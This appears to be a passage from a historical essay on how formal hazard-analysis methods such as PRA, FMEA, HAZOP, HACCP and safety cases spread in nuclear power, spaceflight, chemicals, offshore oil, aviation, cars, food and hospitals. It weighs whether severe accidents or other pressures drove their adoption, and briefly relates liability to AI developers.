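Early on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system and a relief valve opened, as it should have, but then stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close. The operators took this to mean the valve had closed, and coolant escaped through it for more than two hours.

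Emergency pumps started automatically. The operators feared the pumps would fill the system completely, so they cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* attributes the severe core damage to this decision. The operators had poor training and a confusing control room, where more than 100 alarms went off early in the accident. Much of the core melted, but the containment building held and the public received little radiation. The Commission estimated the cost at between $1 billion and $1.86 billion even if the plant could be repaired, so the accident passes the $10 million threshold for a catastrophe used here.

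A valve had failed in almost the same way at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in September 1977. The operators there also cut back the emergency water, but the reactor was running at only 9 per cent power and they isolated the valve after about 20 minutes. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had built both reactors, warned colleagues that the same event at full power could uncover the core. An NRC official and an engineer at another utility raised similar concerns. Nobody passed the warnings on to the other plants, and the near miss did not lead to the change that might have prevented the accident.

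In discussing Three Mile Island, the Commission noted that Rasmussen's team had ranked small leaks as much more likely than large ones and equally capable of melting a core. It argued that after more than 400 reactor-years of American experience, "such an accident should have been expected". That argument works better for a small leak than for a melted core, where it seems too strong. At the study's rate of one in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of a melt in 400 reactor-years was only about 2 per cent.

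Bartel is more cautious. The study's pressurised-water plant, Surry in Virginia, had a different manufacturer and steam generator design, and the team had not identified a sequence in which operators misread an instrument and turned off pumps they needed. But it had identified the general type of accident and correctly expected containment to limit the harm. The NRC could still have acted on those findings. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had told it that its research and regulation paid too little attention to small leaks and human error.

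### From INPO to plant-by-plant examinations

The utilities first responded collectively with a system of inspections. They set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) within nine months of the accident, according to *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*, a fact sheet from the industry's trade association, NEI. INPO's founders explained their plans at a public meeting in March 1980, recorded in the NRC's *Progress, Status & Plans of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1980). William Lee, INPO's chairman, admitted that the industry "had equated safety with compliance with regulation".

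INPO had a budget of $11 million for 1980 and borrowed experienced staff from utilities. Its teams would visit every plant to look at training, maintenance, procedures and emergency planning, and compare each plant with the best in the industry. Lee also expected that a utility would eventually need INPO's certification to qualify for insurance against the cost of buying replacement power after an accident, which gave executives a financial reason to listen. But INPO's teams were judging how well people ran a plant, not searching its design for unknown accident sequences.

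PRA spread more slowly. The NRC paid for research on the gaps that Lewis's group had found, including earthquakes, fires and human error. In 1981 the industry began its own programme on severe accidents, partly to prevent new rules. Its analysts used PRA to argue that such accidents were very unlikely and less harmful than earlier studies had suggested. Firms can therefore also adopt a method because they want less regulation. In February 1984 the NRC issued draft guidance on how its staff might use PRA results.

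The broad requirement came in November 1988, when the NRC sent a letter asking utilities to examine every operating plant systematically for vulnerabilities to severe accidents. Utilities overwhelmingly chose PRA, although the letter allowed other methods. The NRC extended the request to earthquakes, fires and other external events in 1991. In August 1995 it adopted a policy of using PRA more in all regulatory matters, as far as the data and methods allowed, alongside its older design rules.

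Three Mile Island clearly helped PRA spread by making the study look prescient and giving advocates a vivid example. But the NRC had already endorsed wider use before the accident, and it took almost ten years afterward to ask every plant for an examination. The Chernobyl disaster happened during that time, in April 1986, but the NRC had already announced its plan for the examinations in August 1985. West Germany carried out a similar study of its Biblis plant without having had a comparable accident.

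The regulator also acted on at least one of Rasmussen's findings without waiting for the accident it described, though it acted slowly. His team identified the complete loss of electric power as an important danger in 1975, and the NRC issued a rule on it in 1988. No core melt from that cause occurred in the meantime.

### NASA and the numbers it distrusted

NASA had FMEA and fault trees in the 1960s and also tried estimating risk numerically. Engineers later recalled a General Electric calculation that gave Apollo less than a 5 per cent chance of landing astronauts on the Moon and returning them safely. NASA later landed six crews in seven attempts. According to Bartel, the agency backed away from fault trees because their figures were so uncertain, at about the time the nuclear industry was adopting them. Opponents of nuclear power used this to argue against the nuclear industry's statistics.

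FMEA suited NASA better because engineers could list failures and add backups without defending a probability. The Apollo programme issued a formal procedure for failure mode, effects and criticality analysis in August 1966. On 27 January 1967, a fire killed three astronauts in their capsule during a rehearsal on the launch pad. The cabin contained pure oxygen above atmospheric pressure and a lot of flammable material, and the crew could not open the hatch in time.

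NASA's review board found that the people responsible for the test had not recognised it as hazardous. The rocket was unfuelled, and they associated danger with fuel. An FMEA could examine the wiring that probably started the fire, but the oxygen and the flammable material were there by choice and were dangerous without any part breaking. An analysis organised around broken parts could easily miss how bad the result of a spark would be.

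The fire did lead NASA to use formal analysis more widely. According to Ericson's history of fault trees, NASA then hired Boeing to run a new safety programme for Apollo, which included a fault-tree analysis of the whole system. NASA also appointed Jerome Lederer, an aviation safety veteran, to direct safety for its crewed flights. Lederer later joined INPO's advisory council, as did Harold Lewis.

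NASA used FMEA to list the space shuttle's critical items, the parts whose failure could destroy the vehicle. One was the joint between segments of the solid rocket boosters. Two rubber rings sealed each joint, and engineers had first counted the second as a backup. In December 1982 they reclassified the joint because the backup might not work once the booster was under pressure. This meant a single failure there could kill the crew, which NASA's rules did not normally permit. In March 1983 NASA approved a waiver and kept flying the shuttle.

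After a joint in its right booster leaked, Challenger broke apart on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Engineers had identified this failure in the FMEA more than three years earlier. But the list contained many critical items and no good way to tell which were most likely to fail, and a waiver let managers accept the problem without solving it.

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the presidential commission on the accident, asked people at NASA how often they expected to lose a shuttle. Engineers tended to say about once in 100 flights, while managers said once in 100,000. NASA eventually flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two shuttles, or about one in every 68 flights.

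Challenger reopened the question of whether NASA should use quantitative methods, and in 1988 a committee of the National Research Council recommended adding them to the agency's qualitative ones. Some analysts had already begun trials on individual shuttle systems. In 1995 a fuller assessment put the risk of losing a shuttle at between one in 100 and one in 150 per flight, close to what Feynman's engineers had guessed. NASA did not make PRA a formal agency requirement until 2004, eighteen years after Challenger and a year after it lost Columbia and another seven astronauts.

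### HAZOP at ICI

The hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, came from Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), then Britain's largest chemical company. In 1963 one of its divisions was designing a plant to make phenol. Money was short, and managers wanted to know whether they had cut the wrong things from the design. A small team spent three days a week for four months reviewing the plant's diagrams. It borrowed its approach from work study, in which analysts question every step in a job to find a better way. The team found many dangers and operating problems that the designers had missed.

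ICI turned this into a method others could repeat. A team of people with different expertise takes one section of pipe or one vessel at a time and agrees on what it is supposed to do. The leader then applies a short list of guide words, such as "more", "less" and "reverse", to each feature of that intended function.

Suppose a pump sends liquid from a storage tank into a pressurized reactor. The team applies "reverse" to "flow" and asks how the reactor's contents could run back into the tank. They could if the pump stopped while the reactor was still under pressure. The hot mixture would then enter a tank not designed for it, where it might react with the stored liquid and burst the tank. The drawing shows a one-way valve in the line, but such valves can stick open. The team therefore asks the designer for a second valve that closes automatically when the pump stops, and someone takes responsibility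 for answering before the next meeting.

Designers think mainly about how to get liquid into the reactor, and their drawings show flow in that direction. The guide word "reverse", though it sounds too simple to be useful, prompts them to consider liquid flowing back out.

HAZOP spread through ICI during the 1960s as an ordinary part of design. Accidents played some part. ICI had several serious fires in those years, and in 1968 it made Trevor Kletz, who became HAZOP's best-known advocate, a safety adviser. But ICI did the first study because it was worried about costs. H. G. Lawley of ICI published an account of the method in April 1974, two months before the Flixborough explosion, the disaster people most often connect with HAZOP.

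### Flixborough, Seveso and Bhopal

On 1 June 1974 an explosion at a chemical works near Flixborough, in Lincolnshire, killed 28 people. The plant had six reactors in a row. The company had found a crack in the fifth reactor, removed that reactor, and joined the fourth to the sixth with a temporary pipe. The only drawing of the pipe was a full-size chalk sketch on the workshop floor, and nobody properly calculated the forces on it. The works had no qualified mechanical engineer at the time. The pipe gave way, and a cloud of hot cyclohexane escaped and exploded.

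A HAZOP could have caught this only if it had also covered later modifications to the plant, because the pipe was not in the original design. Britain's Chemical Industries Association published a guide to HAZOP in 1977, and companies outside ICI increasingly used it.

Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act, passed on 31 July 1974, followed a report that Lord Robens had delivered in 1972. Parliament was already considering the bill when the Flixborough plant exploded, eight weeks before the Act passed. The explosion led more clearly to a government committee on major hazards, which in 1976 proposed that operators of the most dangerous sites should identify those sites and survey their hazards.

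On 10 July 1976 a reactor at a chemical plant near Seveso, in northern Italy, overheated and released a cloud containing dioxin. Nobody died at once, but the authorities evacuated more than 700 people and slaughtered tens of thousands of animals. In June 1982 the European Community adopted its Seveso Directive, which required companies with large stocks of dangerous substances to identify how major accidents could happen and show regulators what they had done to prevent them. The directive did not prescribe HAZOP or any other named method. Britain put it into effect in 1984 and required a written safety report for the most hazardous sites.

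The worst chemical accident came on the night of 2 December 1984. Water entered a tank of methyl isocyanate at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and the reaction sent a poisonous cloud over the city. The official death toll was initially more than 2,000 and later passed 5,000, and other estimates are much higher. The plant had a refrigeration unit, a scrubber to neutralise gas and a flare to burn it, but none was in a condition to stop the release. A safety team from Union Carbide, the American parent company, had warned in 1982 that the plant could release toxic material.

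American chemical engineers reacted quickly. In 1985 their professional body, AIChE, set up a centre for process safety, which published a guide to hazard-evaluation methods the same year. Federal regulation took much longer. In October 1989 an explosion at a plastics plant in Pasadena, Texas, killed 23 workers. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) proposed a rule in July 1990, and that November Congress ordered the agency to issue one.

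OSHA published the final rule on 24 February 1992. Companies that handle large amounts of certain dangerous chemicals must analyse their processes and update the analysis at least every five years. They can use:

- a what-if analysis, in which a team asks open questions about possible failures;
- a checklist;
- a combination of what-if questions and a checklist;
- HAZOP;
- FMEA;
- fault-tree analysis;
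- an appropriate equivalent.

All these methods existed before Bhopal. The amount of work also depends on which method a company chooses, since a team can finish a checklist far sooner than a HAZOP. But the team must include someone with experience of the process and someone who knows the method, and the company has to resolve the team's recommendations and record how it did so. These duties probably affect a plant's design more than the choice of method does.

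### Piper Alpha and the safety case

Piper Alpha was an oil and gas platform in the British part of the North Sea. On 6 July 1988 workers removed a relief valve from one of two pumps and closed the opening with a metal plate that was not leak-tight. When the second pump stopped that night, the crew on shift started the first one without knowing that its valve was missing. Gas escaped and exploded. The fire then burst large pipelines that carried gas from other platforms, and 167 people died.

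The platform's firewalls were not designed to withstand explosions. Occidental, the operator, had received an internal warning that a long fire fed by high-pressure gas could destroy the structure, but its managers had treated this as too unlikely to plan for.

Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry. His report of November 1990 made 106 recommendations, and the government accepted them all. The central one was that operators should submit a safety case for each installation. In it, they would have to identify how a major accident could happen, assess the risks and show that they had reduced them as far as was reasonably practicable. Cullen also wanted operators to calculate whether a refuge on the platform would protect people long enough for them to escape.

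Other regulators already used this approach. A fire at the Windscale reactor in October 1957 had led Britain to license civil nuclear sites from 1959, and its nuclear inspectors came to expect a safety case for each one. The chemical regulations of 1984 required something similar of large plants on land, so an oil company could need a safety report for its gas terminal on the British coast but not for the platform that supplied it. Norway had asked for risk evaluations of new platform designs since 1981, the year after its *Alexander L. Kielland* platform capsized, killing 123 people.

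The gap existed partly because the Department of Energy was responsible for both offshore safety and getting oil and gas out of the North Sea. The AEC had faced the same conflict before Congress split it up in 1974. On Cullen's recommendation, responsibility for offshore safety moved to the Health and Safety Executive, which already dealt with chemical plants. The new regulations followed in 1992, and after November 1995 no existing installation could operate without a safety case that the regulator had accepted.

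In 1993, the US offshore industry published a voluntary guide to safety management that included hazard analysis, but the federal regulator did not propose making the analysis compulsory until June 2009. It issued the rule in October 2010, six months after the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed eleven people in the Gulf of Mexico. The disaster evidently sped up and widened the rule, which officials had already drafted.

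### How long each requirement took

Subtracting the calendar years gives a rough idea of how closely each requirement followed the accident.

| Industry | Method available | Accident | Broad requirement | Years from method to accident | Years from accident to requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear power | PRA, 1975 | Three Mile Island, 1979 | Plant examinations, 1988 | 4 | 9 |
| US spaceflight | PRA, 1975 | Challenger, 1986 | NASA's PRA requirement, 2004 | 11 | 18 |
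| US chemicals | HAZOP, 1963 | Bhopal, 1984 | OSHA's process-safety rule, 1992 | 21 | 8 |
| British offshore oil | Safety reports on land, 1984 | Piper Alpha, 1988 | Safety-case regulations, 1992 | 4 | 4 |

Piper Alpha is the best evidence for the weak form of the claim, because the inquiry recommended a particular approach, the government accepted it and the rule followed within four years of the accident. The other gaps between accident and requirement are long enough for other events to have contributed. OSHA acted after the Pasadena explosion had killed American workers, and NASA acted after it had lost a second shuttle.

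The table also doesn't show how much the answer depends on the meaning of "broad use". PRA in American nuclear power, and HAZOP and the safety case in their industries, became routine only after severe accidents, as the strong form predicts. The AEC's demand for design-basis analysis did not follow that pattern, and NASA already required FMEA before the Apollo fire. But requiring FMEA did not ensure that NASA acted on later FMEA findings about the shuttle's boosters.

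Someone had put a warning in writing before each of the four accidents: an engineer's memo at Babcock & Wilcox, an entry in NASA's list of critical items, a safety team's report at Union Carbide and a warning about a gas fire at Occidental. People in each organisation had already found a serious hazard, so a duty to look for hazards would not have been enough. Cullen's safety case went further by requiring operators to show a regulator what they had done about the hazards they found, and by making permission to operate depend on what they showed.

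## 1960s to 2020s: certification, contracts and liability spread the methods in aviation, cars, food and hospitals

In aviation, cars, food and hospitals, much of the pressure to adopt formal hazard analysis came from certification, customers' contracts, accreditation and the cost of lawsuits. Disasters therefore explain its adoption less easily here than in the industries where Three Mile Island, Bhopal and Piper Alpha happened. But accidents had also killed people in all four industries, and the usual histories leave out some of them, so each case needs checking for an accident that might have been the real cause.

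### Automatic landing

In the 1950s, fog regularly closed London's airports, and British European Airways (BEA) had several accidents while trying to land in it. A government research unit had developed equipment that could land a military aircraft without the pilot seeing the runway. The equipment had only one control channel, so a single fault could make it fail. *Blind Faith*, Mentour Pilot's history of the project, explains that this was unacceptable for passengers.

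The engineers had to decide how reliable a civil automatic landing system should be, and they had no record of passenger flights to learn from. *Breaking through the 10⁶ barrier* (Howard, 1992) cites a March 1960 paper on the question by Howard and G. S. Bishop, written for a committee of the Air Registration Board, which checked the safety of British aircraft. A BEA Trident made the first automatic landing on a passenger flight in June 1965. By then British engineers were working to a target of no more than one fatal accident in ten million automatic landings, roughly ten times better than pilots were achieving.

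A target like this forces designers to analyse combinations of failures. Suppose one control channel fails once in 1,000 hours, and a failure is fatal only in the last 30 seconds before touchdown. The chance of a fatal failure on any one landing is

0.001 × 30/3,600 = 0.0000083,

which is 83 times the limit. The Trident had three channels, and two that agreed could outvote the third. A wrong command then needs two failures in the same 30 seconds. There are three possible pairs, so the chance is

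3 × 0.0000083² ≈ 0.0000000002,

or about 480 times better than the target. But a common-cause failure with a one-in-ten-million chance of disabling all three channels would use up the whole allowance by itself.

The Board was slow to turn its target into a published rule. Mayes (1968), in *Autolanding and Safety*, reported that the requirements were still technical notes and working drafts because the Board did not want to invent arbitrary rules for something so new. But a manufacturer had to satisfy the Board before an airline could use the system in fog, so the target counts as a regulator's requirement. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) put more weight on experience. Its January 1968 guidance (FAA, 1968) set limits on where an aircraft could touch down and relied on airlines to build confidence during service.

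BEA's accidents in fog explain why it wanted automatic landing, but not why engineers calculated how often the automatic system would fail, because human pilots had been flying the aircraft that crashed. In October 1965 another BEA aircraft, a Vanguard, crashed in fog at Heathrow, killing 36 people. BEA's chairman said that automatic landing would make such accidents almost impossible, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Device To Prevent Landing Mishaps*. A member of parliament asked the government to require it on Vanguards. The minister, Roy Jenkins, replied that a fully automatic system needed more research and development before it could be certificated, as Hansard (1965) records. The crash increased demand for the equipment, but the equipment had to meet a safety standard that predated the crash, which delayed it. In March 1964 another minister had told parliament that civil systems would have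 to meet "exacting safety standards" and undergo extensive trials, according to Hansard (1964).

Automatic landing is a better counterexample than Minuteman to the claim that these methods spread only after accidents. The regulator's standard applied to any manufacturer that wanted approval, and nobody had yet died in an airliner during an automatic landing.

### A rule that ties failure rates to severity

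American regulators made a similar change for aircraft systems in general in 1970, when they revised the rule now known as 25.1309. Until then, they had mainly asked whether an airliner could survive a single fault. The revised rule required manufacturers to also consider several faults together, including faults in separate systems. The FAA's *System Design Analysis* (1982) attributes the change to the growing complexity of aircraft systems and the greater danger if they failed.

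The revised rule requires failures with worse consequences to be less likely. The 1982 guidance added numerical limits of about once in 100,000 flight hours for a failure that significantly reduces the crew's ability to cope, and about once in a billion flight hours for one that prevents the aircraft from flying on and landing safely. For the most serious failures, the FAA said a numerical analysis would generally be necessary, and suggested combining a fault tree with an FMEA. Cabin lights and galleys usually needed only a design review.

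The one-in-a-billion figure came from accident statistics. According to Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments*, airliners in the 1970s had about four accidents per million flight hours from all causes. If aircraft systems caused a tenth of these, the rate for systems was four per ten million hours. Regulators wanted to improve on that and chose one per ten million. They then assumed that a large aircraft has about 100 possible failures that could each cause a fatal accident, so each one could have a hundredth of the total:

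10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per hour.

The figure of 100 was a convenient assumption. The target is also less strict than it sounds. If a fleet flew 15 million hours a year and each of the 100 failures just met its limit, the fleet would average 1.5 fatal accidents a year from these failures.

One accident could plausibly have prompted the 1970 rule without being credited. In January 1969 a United Airlines Boeing 727 took off from Los Angeles with one of its three generators out of service, lost all normal electrical power and crashed into the sea, killing 38 people. The new rule covered just this kind of multiple failure. But the FAA appears to have proposed the amendment in 1968, and it later cited complexity, not a crash, as the reason. Boeing had also been using fault trees on airliners since about 1966. Even so, mechanical failures had been bringing down airliners for decades, so the 1970 rule,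 unlike automatic landing, cannot refute the strong form of the claim.

### The 737 MAX

Two crashes half a century later showed that a required analysis can achieve little if its first step is wrong. A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 157. In both aircraft, a faulty sensor falsely indicated that the nose was much too high relative to the oncoming air, and software called MCAS responded by repeatedly pushing the nose down.

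Boeing had analysed unwanted MCAS activation and rated the hazard "major", the second lowest of four levels, because it expected pilots to recognise the problem and correct it. Boeing's test pilots tried this in a simulator, according to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US accident investigator, the NTSB. But Boeing simulated only the movement of the tail surface that pushes the nose down, not the sensor failure behind it. On the real flights, the sensor failure also made the captain's control column shake and set off airspeed and altitude warnings, which the test pilots did not have to deal with.

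The "major" hazard rating, which rested on an optimistic guess about pilots, determined how much more analysis Boeing had to do. According to the conclusions of KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), as quoted by AirInsight (2019), Boeing had to carry out an FMEA and a fault-tree analysis only for hazards in the two highest categories, both above "major". The Indonesian investigators thought an FMEA could have revealed that one bad sensor was enough to activate MCAS. Boeing had considered using more than one sensor but decided that a "major" hazard didn't require it.

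Boeing followed FAA guidance in assuming that pilots would respond correctly within three seconds. It also failed to consider that MCAS might activate repeatedly, as the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) reported. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS activated more than 20 times in about six minutes. A different crew had encountered the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight and survived by switching off the automatic control of the tail surface. That near miss gave Lion Air and its maintenance staff a warning, but the aircraft stayed in service.

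Boeing had also changed MCAS during development. It first intended the system for unusual manoeuvres at high speed, then extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail further. An international team that included nine foreign aviation authorities reviewed the certification. Its report, the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), found that Boeing had not consistently updated its hazard assessments to reflect these changes, and that the documents submitted to the FAA never evaluated MCAS as a whole. The FAA had delegated much of the approval work to Boeing employees, and the team heard of undue pressure on some of them.

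The accidents led to a more thorough analysis of a system already in service. The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) records that a technical board set up after the crashes had Boeing explain how its separate hazard assessments fitted together and submit its final fault trees for MCAS. In 2024 the FAA also issued a broader rule, *System Safety Assessments*, citing both past accidents and incidents and the risks of new flight-control technology. The crashes may have helped get the rule adopted, but they cannot have been its origin, because regulators and manufacturers had drafted much of the change by 2002.

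### Cars

The American carmakers Ford, General Motors and Chrysler spread FMEA through their purchasing departments. They bought many of their parts from outside suppliers, and each carmaker had its own quality manual. In 1993 they published a common guide to FMEA, and in 1994 they combined their requirements in a standard called QS-9000. To keep the carmakers' business, suppliers had to produce FMEAs for their parts and for the processes that made them. Chrysler and General Motors also gave suppliers until 1997 to obtain a certificate from an outside auditor.

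No law required any of this. The carmakers were competing with Japanese companies whose cars had fewer defects, and suppliers disliked meeting three sets of rules. A part that breaks under warranty costs the carmaker money even if nobody gets hurt. FMEA catches both dangerous failures and expensive ones, which made it much easier to justify to a purchasing manager.

Many histories of FMEA say that Ford took up the method because of the Pinto, though they rarely cite a document. The car's fuel tank could rupture and catch fire when another car hit it from behind. In February 1978 a California jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages over one such fire, which the judge cut to $3.5 million. Ford recalled 1.5 million cars that June. If the histories are right, Ford adopted FMEA in response to deaths and lawsuits, and thousands of other companies adopted it about 15 years later because their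 contracts required it.

By the 1990s cars contained far more electronics, and a fault in a computer could brake or steer the car. ISO 26262, an international standard published in 2011, deals with such faults. Engineers first rate each hazard in three ways:

- severity, from 1 to 3;
- exposure, meaning how often the car is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous, from 1 to 4;
- controllability, from 1 (nearly everyone could avoid harm) to 3 (hardly anyone could).

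The standard uses a table to convert the ratings into a safety level, but adding the ratings gives the same result. A total of 10 means level D, the strictest, while 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Anything lower needs only ordinary quality control.

Suppose a fault could make a car swerve on a motorway. The swerve could kill people, cars spend a lot of time on motorways, and few drivers could correct it. The fault therefore rates 3 for severity, 4 for exposure and 3 for controllability, which puts it at level D. If the team decides that nearly every driver could correct the swerve, controllability falls to 1 and the fault drops to level B. The standard strongly recommends a top-down method such as a fault tree only for levels C and D. This rating system has the same weakness as Boeing's assessment of MCAS, because how thorough the analysis has to be depends on a guess about how people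 will react.

Litigation and recalls probably helped ISO 26262 more after it existed than before. The international committee had been working on the standard since 2005 and published a full draft in 2009. In August 2009 a Lexus sped out of control near San Diego and crashed, killing four people, and Toyota recalled millions of vehicles over unintended acceleration. European law gave carmakers a more lasting reason to follow ISO 26262 and to require it from their suppliers. Under a 1985 directive, manufacturers can generally escape liability for a defect that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed. A published method of looking for defects makes that defence harder.

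The car industry can't be a counterexample to the strong form of the claim, because fatal crashes were already common, with about 40,000 deaths on American roads in 1993 alone. But it does show that a contract can spread a method through an industry without a particular disaster prompting it.

### Food

Hazard analysis and critical control points (HACCP) grew out of work on food for spaceflight that the food company Pillsbury began with NASA and a US Army laboratory around 1960. Food poisoning could put an astronaut in serious danger. The usual way to check food was to test samples of the finished product, but testing destroys the samples and is a poor way to find rare contamination. If one pouch in 100 is contaminated, a company has to test about 300 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding a bad one. If one in 1,000 is contaminated, it has to test about 3,000.

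The Army laboratory already used a version of FMEA, and Pillsbury applied the same thinking to food production. For each ingredient and each step, its staff asked what could go wrong and where they could prevent it. A step where control is essential is a critical control point. Cooking is one such point for a hamburger. The producer sets a limit, such as a minimum temperature at the centre of the meat, measures the temperature regularly, and decides in advance what to do with meat that doesn't reach it. It also keeps records so that someone else can check.

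NASA wanted this method before anyone had fallen seriously ill from food in space. As with the Minuteman contract, an unusually demanding customer faced a new danger. But NASA's requirement covered only a few suppliers, and the method took much longer to reach ordinary food.

Accidents helped spread Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP) in the food industry. In 1971 glass got into one of Pillsbury's infant cereals, and the company extended HACCP to its consumer products. The same year a man in New York died of botulism from canned soup, and in 1973 the Food and Drug Administration issued rules for canned food that used similar principles. A National Academy of Sciences committee recommended HACCP for the food industry in 1985, but most companies still did not have to use it.

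In early 1993 undercooked hamburgers from the Jack in the Box restaurant chain caused an outbreak of a dangerous strain of *E. coli*. More than 700 people fell ill and four children died. Washington State had raised its minimum cooking temperature to 155°F, but the chain was still cooking to the federal standard of 140°F. The outbreak also exposed a weakness in meat inspection, which relied heavily on sight and smell and so could miss *E. coli*, which inspectors cannot see or smell. Jack in the Box adopted its own HACCP programme, and in July 1996 the Department of Agriculture required one at every meat and poultry plant it inspected. The largest plants had to comply by January 1998 and the smallest by January 2000.

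The outbreak clearly drove the meat rule, but it is a weaker explanation for HACCP elsewhere. The Food and Drug Administration required HACCP for seafood in December 1995, after years of work that began before the outbreak. In June 1993 the European Community told food businesses in general to apply HACCP principles, in a directive already in preparation when the American children died.

### Hospitals

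In November 1999 the US Institute of Medicine estimated that medical errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 hospital patients a year. The range came from studies of patients' records in New York, Colorado and Utah. Researchers have argued ever since about how many of those deaths better care would have prevented, but the figures received enormous publicity. From July 2001 the Joint Commission, a private body that accredits most American hospitals, required each hospital to choose at least one high-risk process a year and analyse how it could fail.

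Accreditation is legally voluntary, but it is one of the main ways for a hospital to qualify for payments from Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, so few hospitals could afford to ignore the Joint Commission.

The Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs a large hospital system, adapted FMEA for health care. James Bagian, an engineer and former astronaut, led its patient safety centre. Under the department's method, a team scores each possible failure from 1 to 4 for severity and from 1 to 4 for probability, then multiplies the two scores. The team looks further at any failure that scores 8 or more, and at any lower-scoring failure that could make the whole process fail by itself. Suppose a ward keeps concentrated potassium chloride next to a harmless salt solution in a similar vial. Injecting the potassium chloride by mistake could stop a patient's heart, so severity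 is 4. If the mix-up is uncommon, probability might be 2, which gives a score of 8. The team could then remove the concentrated drug from the ward, which is a much better remedy than a warning label.

Individual accidents did contribute. In 1994 Betsy Lehman, a health reporter for the *Boston Globe*, died after a Boston hospital gave her an overdose of chemotherapy, and the Institute of Medicine used her case near the beginning of its report. But the estimate of total deaths better explains a national requirement, because hospital errors usually kill one patient at a time and most never make the news.

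In 2009 Shebl, Franklin and Barber reported an experiment in which two hospital teams separately applied FMEA to the same process, the use of two antibiotics. Each team found at least 50 possible failures, but fewer than one in five appeared on both lists. Both teams would have passed an accreditation check that looked only for a completed form.

### Liability and insurance

Liability, unlike regulation, leaves a company to decide how to reduce its accidents. American factories are the classic example. Around 1900 an injured worker usually had to sue the employer and prove negligence, and could lose if a fellow worker had caused the accident or if the court decided that taking the job meant accepting the risk. Crystal Eastman studied a year of fatal work accidents around Pittsburgh for a 1910 book. In more than half of the cases in which a married man died, the employer paid his family $100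 or less.

Most US states passed workers' compensation laws between 1911 and 1920. These laws made employers pay for injuries regardless of fault, and many insurers charged more to companies with bad accident records. The historian Mark Aldrich argues in *Safety First* (1997) that this made accidents expensive enough for companies to invest in preventing them. Employers and insurers hired safety engineers, put guards on machines and collected accident statistics. The National Safety Council, which helped spread these practices, began work in 1913.

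Workers' compensation laws owed more to thousands of ordinary injuries, and to an unpredictable legal system that many employers also disliked, than to the Triangle Shirtwaist factory fire in New York, the most obvious accident that could have prompted them. The fire killed 146 garment workers on 25 March 1911 and led to many new fire and factory laws. But New York had already passed a compensation law in 1910, which the state's highest court struck down the day before the fire, and several other states were already preparing laws.

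Employer liability had an uneven effect on safety. The economic historian Price Fishback found that fatal accident rates in coal mines rose after states made employers more liable. Miners worked in small groups far from their supervisors, so companies could not easily control how carefully they worked, and the promise of compensation may have led some miners to take more risks. Factory owners could watch their workers more closely and change the machines. Liability also created demand for safety work in general, such as installing machine guards, which doesn't require a formal method like fault tree analysis.

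Liability works best when accidents are frequent and the company responsible can pay for the damage. Suppose a company worth $1 billion has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $100 million a year. But the company can lose only the $1 billion it has, so its own expected loss is $1 million a year, and it has little financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. Insurance helps only if the law makes the company buy enough cover and the insurer checks the company's practices. If an AI system's first severe accident could be that large, the threat of a lawsuit will not by itself give the developer enough reason to prevent it.

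### What the cases add up to

The table brings together the industries described so far. Spaceflight, aviation and cars have two rows each because different pressures brought in different methods.

| Industry | Method available | First broad requirement | Immediate trigger | Prior voluntary use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US missiles | Fault trees, about 1962 | Minuteman contract, by 1963 | Fear of an accidental launch | Bell's study of Minuteman |
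| US nuclear power | PRA, 1975 | Plant examinations, 1988 | Existing policy, strengthened by Three Mile Island | Industry studies from 1981 |
| US spaceflight: FMEA | By the early 1960s | Apollo procedure, 1966 | Untried technology | Unclear |
| US spaceflight: PRA | 1975 | NASA requirement, 2004 | Challenger, then Columbia | Shuttle trials from the 1980s |
| US chemicals | HAZOP, 1963 | OSHA rule, 1992 | Bhopal, then Pasadena | ICI in the 1960s, others after 1977 |
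| British offshore oil | Safety reports on land, 1984 | Safety-case regulations, 1992 | Piper Alpha | Limited |
| British airliners: automatic landing | Reliability analysis, 1960 | Regulator's target, early 1960s | New technology | Airline and manufacturers helped develop it |
| US airliners: all systems | Fault trees, about 1962 | Revised rule 25.1309, 1970 | Growing complexity | Boeing from about 1966 |
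| US cars: parts | FMEA, by the 1960s | QS-9000, 1994 | Carmakers' contracts | Ford from the late 1970s |
| Cars: electronics | General industrial standard, 1998 | ISO 26262, 2011 | More electronics, fear of liability | Some companies worked from drafts |
| US meat | HACCP, 1960s | Department of Agriculture rule, 1996 | *E. coli* outbreak, 1993 | Pillsbury and some others from the 1970s |
| US hospitals | FMEA, by the 1960s | Accreditation rule, 2001 | Estimate of total deaths | A few hospitals |

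A severe accident best explains four of the twelve requirements: PRA at NASA and the rules for chemicals, offshore oil and meat. Nuclear power is a mixed case. Something else better explains the other seven, but most of those do not refute the strong form, because many people had already died in accidents involving cars, airliners and hospital care, and there had been expensive rocket explosions before Apollo required FMEA. The two counterexamples are automatic landing and Minuteman. Both involved a new technology and an authority that could refuse to let it into service. In both, the requirement came only a few years after the method, which is among the shortest gaps of the twelve. HAZOP and HACCP each took about 30 years or more to become compulsory in the rules listed here.

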